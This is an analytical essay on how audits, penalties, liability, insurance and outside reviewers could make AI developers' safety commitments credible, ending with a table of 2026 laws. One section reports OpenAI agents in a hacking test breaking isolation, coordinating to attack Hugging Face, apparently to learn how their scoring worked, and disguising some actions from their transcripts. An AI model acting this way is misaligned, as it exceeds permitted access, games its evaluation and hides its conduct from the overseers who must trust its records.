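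On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, potentially harming paying customers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite no leaked documents because, they say, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

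The allegations are unproven, but they create a problem for developers. A conditional promise works only if rivals can see it, and the more clearly a developer states it, the more it resembles an offer to collude.

Hidden risk makes it difficult to tell good agreements from bad ones. In the running example, an agreement to hold back a high-risk model leaves the public up to 60 better off, while an agreement to hold back a low-risk one leaves it 10 worse off. In both cases, outsiders see only companies agreeing not to release a product.

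The companies' motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown might protect its lead, so the request is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its models are, even if the concern is sincere. The Trump administration called the industry's request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

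Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for all their joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that several existing routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight, already give them more room for this work than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for testing biological risks, for instance, restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates.

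A shared verifier could reduce the legal risk, because each developer could report to it without discussing its plans with the others. That wouldn't be a complete defense, since companies can also collude through an intermediary. Developers would probably be safer if a government set the conditions for holding a model and each company answered to it separately.

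## What an auditor must detect and what a penalty must cost

In the reversed case, where a dangerous model is worth 14 to its developer and a safe one 10, no release fee can stop the dangerous model without also stopping the safe one. A third party that tests released models could instead charge the developer only when a model appears dangerous. The test doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it flags a high-risk release with probability d, the detection rate, and a low-risk release with probability a, the false-alarm rate. The developer pays a penalty F whenever the test flags a model.

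The developer will hold a high-risk model if the penalty it expects is at least 14, and release a low-risk one if the penalty it expects is at most 10:

dF ≥ 14

aF ≤ 10

The safety policy therefore holds for any penalty in this range:

14/d ≤ F ≤ 10/a

The range is empty unless d/a is at least 1.4, meaning that the test flags dangerous models at least 1.4 times as often as safe ones. The threshold is 1.4 because a dangerous model is worth 1.4 times as much to the developer as a safe one. A release fee works like a test that flags every model, so its ratio is only 1.

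If d is 0.7 and a is 0.1, any penalty from 20 to 100 works. At 20, the developer of a safe model expects to lose 2 to false alarms and keep 8. If a dangerous model were worth 400, d would have to be at least 40 times a. A test that caught 70 percent of dangerous models could then flag no more than 1.75 percent of safe ones, and the penalty would have to be at least 571.

### Where in the range to set the penalty

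A penalty of 20, the bottom of the range, is enough only if the developer knows the risk. Suppose its tests lead it to put the chance of high risk at r. A release is then worth 10 + 4r to it, and the expected penalty is (0.1 + 0.6r)F. If F is 20, it will release any model unless it is certain that the risk is high. The public wants a hold whenever r is above 1/7, and F must be about 57 to make the developer hold in those cases. A developer that is sure its model is safe then expects to lose 5.7 of its 10 to false alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 percent, F would have to rise to about 97, but the same developer would expect to lose only about 1.

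False alarms also make the penalty hard to enforce. If the developer knows the risk and the penalty works, it never releases a high-risk model, so every model the test flags is safe. A government that understands this will be tempted to waive the penalty, but a developer that expects a waiver will release its dangerous models too.

### When the developer can't pay enough

Suppose the developer gains 14 by releasing a dangerous model and can pay a penalty of at most 15. To deter release, the detection rate must then be at least 14/15, or about 0.93. At a rate of 0.7, the expected penalty is only 10.5, so the developer releases the model and comes out 3.5 ahead. If the developer could pay less than 14, even a perfect test wouldn't deter it.

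The public could make up the difference by paying 3.5 for a hold. A developer with a safe model would still prefer to release it, since release would be worth 8.5 after accounting for false alarms. But a developer with a worthless model could again collect the payment by calling it dangerous.

Auditing only some releases raises the necessary penalty. If the third party tests one release in four, chosen at random, both rates fall to a quarter, and the workable range of penalties rises from 20–100 to 80–400. The accuracy condition doesn't change, because the ratio of the two rates is the same. But if the developer can pay no more than 15, the third party has to test at least 93 percent of releases, even with a perfect test.

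An audit can also miss faults because it covers only some of a company's controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and about 0.69 over three annual audits. In the reversed case, the penalty would have to be at least 44 with one audit or 20 with three, but a dangerous model could do its damage in the first year.

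*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving detection within each audit, or inspecting the controls most likely to be faulty, rather than hiring more auditors. Targeting inspections is harder when the risk is hidden, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which models are dangerous. The auditor would have to choose based on something observable, such as the computing power used in training.

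### Why an auditor and a penalty need each other

The expected penalty for releasing a dangerous model is the detection rate times the penalty, so it is zero if either one is zero. The developer keeps its full gain of 14 if the auditor always finds the danger but can't impose a penalty, or if the fine is enormous but nobody can tell when to impose it. Economists call information and punishment complements because each makes the other more effective. Raising the detection rate by 0.1 adds 10 to the expected penalty if the fine is 100, but only 2 if it is 20.

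Publishing the audit results could serve as the punishment instead of a fine. In the earlier reputation example, the developer values each round's payoff at 0.9 times that of the round before. Suppose the public never again trusts a developer whose model the auditor flags. With a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a flagged developer loses future business worth about 42, and a 70 percent chance of that loss outweighs the gain of 14 from breaking the promise. The promise holds, but false alarms would eventually ruin an honest developer, and they reduce the value of its business from 80 to about 47.

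Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed how far a government can substitute punishment for detection. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters them equally well and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then to catch very few offenders and punish them severely. In the reversed case, the third party could test 1 percent of releases and charge the developer 2,000 when a test flags a model, which still gives an expected penalty of 14 for a dangerous model. But a developer that earns 10 from a safe model probably couldn't pay 2,000.

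Becker gives other reasons not to go to this extreme. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. False accusations are another reason. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies a firm that screens applicants, some of whom cheat. More auditing helps until it deters the cheaters. Beyond that point it only adds false accusations, and eventually qualified applicants stay away. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and penalizes less.

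The third party can also save money by checking only the claims that a developer might gain from faking. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, models an investor and a firm that alone knows how much its project earned. The investor can find out only through an expensive but always accurate audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract requires the firm to pay a fixed amount, and the investor audits only when the firm says it can't pay. Reports of a good year don't need an audit, because a firm that falsely reported one would have to pay more. The contract resembles a bond, with the audit corresponding to bankruptcy.

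In the running example, a developer that reports high risk and holds its model gains nothing by lying, so only releases need checking. If the public paid for holds, it would have to check those too. Townsend also shows that auditing at random can work better than auditing every time, because the threat of an audit is enough to keep the firm honest. If the punishment for a false report were severe enough, audits could be almost as rare as in Becker's extreme case.

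This assumes that the auditor audits as often as promised. Suppose each audit costs the auditor 1, and the auditor earns 20 for catching a dangerous model and catches 70 percent of those it tests. Auditing is then worthwhile only if at least one in 14 released models is dangerous. If the auditor can choose how often to check, about that share of releases will be dangerous. If the share were lower, the auditor would stop checking, and developers would release more dangerous models.

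Doubling the penalty wouldn't reduce that share, because it would let the auditor check half as often while keeping developers equally tempted. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its model of AI oversight. It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments did reduce inspections, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Fixing the audit rate in advance avoids the paradox if someone enforces the rule.

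### Rewarding a clean result

The ratio d/a must be at least 1.4 if the third party can only penalize. If it can also reward a model that passes, a much weaker test is enough. With a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, suppose the developer pays 21 if the test flags its model and receives 2.33 if it doesn't. For a safe model, the reward and penalty cancel out on average, since 0.9 × 2.33 ≈ 0.1 × 21. For a dangerous one, the developer expects to lose 0.7 × 21 − 0.3 × 2.33 ≈ 14, which cancels its entire gain. The safety policy now holds, and false alarms no longer reduce the developer's average profit.

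This works with any test that flags dangerous models more often than safe ones, even if only slightly. If the test flagged 12 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, a penalty alone would fail, but a penalty of 630 combined with a reward of 70 would succeed.

It is an example of a general result about signals correlated with private information, which Crémer and McLean helped to establish. In Riordan and Sappington's *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988), a buyer doesn't know a seller's costs, but both later see a public signal correlated with them. The paper gives conditions under which the buyer does as well as if it knew the costs. Danau and Vinella's *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (2016) explains that the contract is a lottery that rewards each kind of seller for one value of the signal and punishes it equally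 for all the others.

A weaker test requires larger stakes, and few companies could risk 630 on a test that barely distinguishes danger from safety. Danau and Vinella point out that the original results assume limited liability doesn't protect the informed party. Developers do have limited liability, so the test's accuracy still matters.

### When the accident is the test

Liability law works like an audit in which the accident is the signal. If only dangerous models cause disasters, there are no false alarms, but the detection rate is just the chance that a dangerous model causes one. The table shows three kinds of danger that each cost the public 60 on average. The last column gives the assets a developer must have at stake for the threat of damages to outweigh its gain of 14.

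| Chance of disaster | Loss if it happens | Assets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,000 | 233 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 14,000 |

If the developer could pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay 60 in each case and would hold back the model. But if it has assets of 200, the amount it expects to pay falls from 12 to 2 to 0.2 as the disaster becomes rarer and larger. Liability therefore deters it less and less, and it releases the model in all three cases.

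Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. A utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might also spend too little on running it safely. The problem is less severe if people are liable only when they are negligent, because proper care then frees them from liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely. For AI, a court would have to decide what proper care was and whether the developer had taken it, which may depend on what the developer knew about the risk.

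Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes people who can't pay from people who never get caught, two problems that earlier writers often treated as one. A higher penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught, but it has no effect on a company that is already certain to go bankrupt.

An insurer can pay for more harm than the developer can, but a developer with few assets has little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that AI developers would insure against catastrophes only if the law required it. Premiums based on risk would then make them pay for expected losses in advance. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*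 (2005) concludes that insurance requirements tend to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can weaken the incentive for care if they can't.

In the reversed case, an insurer that could identify dangerous models would charge 60 to cover one and nothing to cover a safe one, and the developer would keep its safety policy. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart might charge everyone the average, 0.2 × 60 = 12. At that price the developer would release only dangerous models, because a safe one is worth just 10. The insurer would lose money until it raised the premium to 60, and then nobody would release anything, so insurance without a test would be no better than a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from their corporate policies.

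### Developers who honestly expect less harm

Liability can fail even if the developer could pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the public thinks a model has a 6 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, but the developer sincerely believes the chance is 1 percent. The developer expects to pay 10 in damages and gain 14 from release, so it releases the model. Its belief is private, so a regulator can't simply adjust the damages to correct for it.

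The model by Guerreiro and colleagues has two periods. In the first, the developer sells its product to some or all of the population, and the more users the product has, the more likely everyone is to learn how much harm it does. In the second, the product goes on general sale or comes off the market. A tax equal to the actual harm to households leads the developer to make the right choice in both periods if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic than society.

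A tax set in advance works well in the second period, when the regulator can leave a beneficial product untaxed and take all the revenue from a harmful one. It works less well for controlling the size of the trial, because more optimistic developers want larger trials and a single tax per user can't get them all to choose the right size.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule instead. If the uncertainty is low, the regulator permits full release. Otherwise it caps the number of people in a beta test, and after seeing the results either approves the product or withdraws it. Suppose the right number of testers is 1,000, and different developers would choose 5,000, 20,000 or everybody. A cap of 1,000 produces the same trial in every case, so the regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes. The rule also works under limited liability, because it doesn't depend on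 collecting damages afterwards.

The paper presents Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real case of such testing. But that release went to selected organizations, and a trial among careful users may show little about what criminals would do with the same model. The rule also assumes that a release can be reversed. If it can't, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator can only allow or forbid the release at the start.

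More fundamentally, the two-stage rule is meant for honest disagreement, not for hidden risk. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. Frontier developers know more, but they may disagree with regulators and couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe. Approval after a trial looks better suited to them, provided a third party runs the trial or can check its results.

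### Complying on paper

A company can also meet every visible requirement while doing little to reduce the danger. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, call this proxy compliance. In their model, an AI vendor chooses how auditable its system is and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer buys only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The regulator can penalize the vendor only if there is evidence of harm, and that evidence depends on both auditability and monitoring.

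The vendor does exactly enough to meet the auditability standard, because going further would cost money and produce more evidence against it. How much it spends on reducing harm depends on the penalty it expects, which is small if the customer doesn't monitor. A customer has less reason to monitor if switching vendors would be expensive, because it can do little with what it finds.

In a worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to reduce that chance to zero.

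| Setting | Reduction in chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 23 points | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audit | 33 points | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audit | 60 points | 0% |

The vendor is equally auditable in all three settings, so anyone who judged it by its paperwork would see no difference. Lower switching costs reduce the harm, but the independent audit accounts for most of the reduction. In this example, an audit less than half as strong as the one in the last row would also eliminate the harm, however expensive switching was. A charge for actual harm would help too, because the vendor can't avoid it by limiting the evidence, but the model assumes the vendor can pay any amount.

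Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and they assume that everyone knows how risky the system is before the vendor acts. A developer with hidden risk could even more easily comply only on paper, since outsiders wouldn't know how much protection its model needed. They also warn that an audit can become proxy compliance, because auditors and the companies they examine may both benefit from looking rigorous. Such audits would add little to the detection rate, however frequent they were.

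## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor that finds a dangerous model may keep quiet if the developer hired it, because it could lose the client to a more agreeable auditor next year. The public then has the same difficulty with the auditor as with the developer, since it can't see what either found. Six large developers have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so these incentives will soon matter in practice.

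### What keeps an auditor honest

Suppose a developer's future business is worth $5 million to its auditor, which will lose it by reporting that a model is dangerous. A false report keeps the client, but somebody may re-check the work and penalize the auditor. The auditor will report honestly if:

chance of a re-check × penalty for a false report > value of keeping the client

If one report in ten gets a re-check, the penalty must exceed $50 million. If those re-checks expose only half of false reports, the penalty must exceed $100 million. An auditor with only $10 million to lose would need to face a re-check more than half the time, even if re-checks caught every false report.

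Few organizations that test frontier models could pay a $50 million penalty. METR is among the better funded, with commitments of around $71 million raised over six months, according to an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. It is easier to reduce what an auditor gains by pleasing its client. If somebody else assigns and pays the auditor, a lenient report might be worth only $200,000 to it, for the chance of consulting work later. A penalty just above $2 million would then be enough to deter leniency.

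Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyzed the same problem as collusion. A principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence, which the agent can pay the supervisor to hide. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it. In the reversed case of the running example, the developer would pay up to 14 to conceal a dangerous model, so the reward has to be at least 14. If side payments are awkward to arrange and the auditor receives only half of what the developer spends, a reward of 7 is enough. But if auditors could fake evidence, the reward would tempt them to invent dangers.

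A certifier can also be useless without lying. In Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), a monopoly certifier chooses its fee and how much to reveal. Suppose products are worth anywhere from 0 to 1 to buyers, with every value equally likely. The certifier can pass every product and charge just under 0.5. Buyers will pay 0.5, the average value, for a certified product, and nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume the worst about it. Every seller therefore buys a certificate that gives buyers no information about its product, and the certifier keeps almost all of what buyers pay. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

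Competition is less reassuring if developers want lenient certifiers. In the reversed case, a developer that hired a certifier before learning the risk would expect a payoff of about 9.9 with the weakest test the public would accept and 8 with a perfect test. It would therefore pay more for the weak test, even though that test misses two-thirds of dangerous models.

The public may also not know whether a particular auditor has given in to pressure. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models someone who commissions a study and can sometimes alter the report, and shows that a slightly greater chance of influence can make the report's value to that person collapse. In the running example, suppose the official test is perfect but the developer can turn a bad result into a good one with probability two-thirds. The public is then barely willing to accept a good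 result, and the developer's expected payoff is 9.9. If that probability rises any further, the public refuses every release and the developer gets nothing. The public gets 0 either way, so only the developer loses when the public thinks its auditor is too easily influenced.

Lipnowski and colleagues also find that a less trustworthy institution can leave the audience better off, because the person commissioning the study may have to make it more informative to be believed.

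### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter, and that changing them works, comes from audits of industrial pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain plants to submit environmental audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year field experiment, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

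The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers and the regulator randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold payment. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

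The researchers had engineers measure emissions in both groups. Auditors under the old system had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants in both groups, and they too reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors.

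Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This average effect was modest and came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed for some other reason. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

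The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat. A regulator could end that dependence with the same three changes. The re-checks are harder to copy, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A second team would need the first team's records to tell a missed danger from a dishonest report. Re-checking is easier for AI in one respect, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while emissions change from day to day.

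Gujarat also had many firms that could do the audits. Very few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so random assignment might mean choosing among three or four. Adding evaluators would expose the developer's secrets to more people. Truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the plants. A truthful report on an AI model won't stop a release unless somebody has the power to act on it.

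A fixed fee removes the auditor's reason to please the client but gives it no reason to work hard. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) studies an intermediary that privately decides how thoroughly to investigate, and gives AI auditors as an example. The intermediary can't alter its findings, and its employer can base payment only on what the audience then does, such as allowing a release. The paper proves that a fixed fee produces the right investigation if the intermediary values the results exactly as its employer does. An auditor that doesn't care about the results would collect the fee and test as little as possible. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy addressed this, but such a bonus requires someone to find out the truth later.

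### Four ways to arrange the job

The main proposals for checking AI developers differ in who chooses the checker, who pays it and what it stands to lose.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays it | What it risks by being lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Its reputation |
| Licensed private verifier | Developer, from those with a license | Developer | Its license |
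| Compulsory insurer | Developer, from those willing to insure it | Developer, through premiums | Its own capital |
| Government inspector | Government | Usually taxpayers | Public criticism, but rarely money |

A developer can hire its own auditor without a new law and give it access quickly, but the auditor then has a reason to please its client. Approving a model that caused a disaster could damage the auditor's reputation and drive away its other clients. That deterrent is weak when disasters are rare, because an auditor could approve dangerous models for years before anything happened.

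Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" are meant to combine private expertise with public control. Governments would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers, which would compete to certify developers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay in AI Frontiers, describes how the idea has spread to legislation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which a state agency may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency does and can update their standards faster than a legislature can.

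The essay's objection is that developers would typically still select and pay the verifiers. Hadfield answers that the government can hold verifiers to account through their licenses. The strength of that threat depends on how many clients a verifier has. If it has five, each worth $5 million, an honest bad report costs it $5 million and losing its license costs it $25 million, so a re-check rate of 20 percent is enough to keep it honest. If it has only one client, an honest bad report loses everything the license was worth, so it is better off lying unless detection is certain. With so few frontier developers, some verifiers could easily be in that position. A licensing law could assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, as Gujarat did with auditors.

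The Institute for Law & AI essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance. Unlike an auditor paid a fee, an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to assess the danger accurately. It might hire the same evaluators a developer would, but it would want them to look for problems.

Insurance may fail to deter a dangerous release because no insurer can cover unlimited losses. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 6,000. If the policy covers at most 1,000, the insurer expects to pay only 10 and can profitably sell the policy for slightly more. A developer that gains 14 from the release will buy the policy and go ahead. The premium would deter the developer only if the policy covered at least 1,400, the same amount the developer would need in its own assets to be deterred without insurance. A government could cover losses above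 the insurer's limit and charge for doing so, but it would then have to estimate the risk itself.

Government inspectors don't need to win clients, and they can have legal powers that no private auditor has. Supporters of private verification object that agencies know less about these systems than the companies that build them. Governments can address this by hiring or commissioning specialists. Gujarat's regulator, for example, relied on private auditors but arranged for the plants to no longer choose or pay them. A harder problem is that a government may itself want a model released, for economic or military reasons, and its inspectors may feel pressure to approve it.

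### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains unusually detailed rules for outside review. They require a full review of a Risk Report only if both Anthropic concludes that a model in it crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that its readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the company's oversight trust can find that redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

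Anthropic's declaration in November that the threshold had been met referred to its overall rate of progress, but the review rule refers to models, so it is not entirely clear whether the declaration alone makes a review compulsory. At least 200 employees receive the complete report and can object if they think the company has misjudged its redactions.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Under the policy, reviewers also shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. An organization that gets 80 percent of its income from AI developers could presumably meet that standard, although it could lose most of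 its income by offending them.

Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information such as a model's size, cost or architecture. They must also say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements with the company.

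Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the responsible officer have normally approved the report, along with any plans for release. A critical review could embarrass the company but might come too late to change the decision. Anthropic says it is working toward finishing reviews before the board and trust consider the report.

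About once a year, a third party must also check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and briefed the trust, but would not have to check whether the risk was as low as the report claimed.

Outsiders have disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) examined the automated-research section of the company's February Risk Report and judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

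The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that a company doesn't veto, so the lack of interference in published reviews is less reassuring than it looks.

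Anthropic offered better terms in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in the company's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

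The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it did. The public now has an outside assessment, which is an improvement, but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

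### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI shows what outsiders could learn after a serious incident and how much the company could decide for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the group's access in detail. METR spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring of their test worked. In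 about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, so even the raw records weren't fully reliable.

OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days. It invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and again to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. An auditor with two days and no right to return would not have corrected that mistake. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

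OpenAI chose the seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Those limits left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune (2026) noted that the public relies on OpenAI's own report for events before and after the attack. METR didn't check the claims in that report. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

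OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except a general description of the terms. METR reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's text indicated otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work.

An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose its access to developers, much as an auditor can lose a paying client. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR's candor about the pressure is a good sign, but the pressure would be smaller if investigators had a legal right of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR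 urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

### Checking a secret rule

When a developer has good reason to keep its rule or its test results secret, it could give the rule in confidence to a trusted mediator. The mediator would first confirm that the rule had certain properties. For example, if the rule allowed a release after one test result, it should also allow one after any better result. Later, the mediator would confirm that the developer's decision followed the rule.

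But mediators have incentives too. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay to publish one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. If the offer met the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so it had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to it. But the lawyer leaked the minimum, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

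The cryptographic method that Canetti and colleagues propose does the mediator's job without anyone to bribe. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Applied to a safety policy, it might work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer publishes a string of numbers that fixes its secret rule, and proves that the rule has the promised properties.
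2. An auditor tests the model and adds a digital signature to the result, which also stays secret.
3. The developer announces its decision and proves that the rule, applied to the signed result, leads to that decision.

If the developer changed the rule after seeing the result, the proof would almost certainly fail. This guarantee, like the encryption that protects web browsing, depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. The public would learn nothing about the rule or the score beyond what the decision reveals.

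The auditor's signature in the second step keeps the developer from entering a false result, and is an addition to what Canetti and colleagues describe. Someone still has to choose the auditor, pay them and re-check their work. The rule also has to be precise enough for a computer to apply, such as a cutoff on a test score. Current safety policies leave many important decisions to judgment, and this kind of proof cannot show that a company's judgment was sound.

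## The laws and agreements in place at the end of 2026

To make a developer's promise believable, outside institutions have to do five things: prevent the developer from quietly changing the published rule, observe the risk, compare the developer's conduct with the rule, punish breaches, and stay independent of the developer. None of the main arrangements in place in December 2026 does all five well.

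| | Fixes the rule | Observes the risk | Compares conduct with the rule | Punishes a breach | Independent of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Partly: developer must publish changes within 30 days | Mostly through the developer's own reports and its employees | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The enforcer is, but most of the evidence isn't |
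| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly: the code lists the dangers to cover | Developer's reports, plus the power to evaluate models | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue | Yes |
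| White House accord | No: each company sets its own standards | Internal team and hired auditor | Auditor and board committee | None | No |
| Federal early access and export controls | Few published rules | Access before release | Officials' judgment | Can force a model off the market | Yes, but the government is also a customer |

### California's million-dollar penalty

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. The developer decides the framework's content but must then follow it. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which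 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

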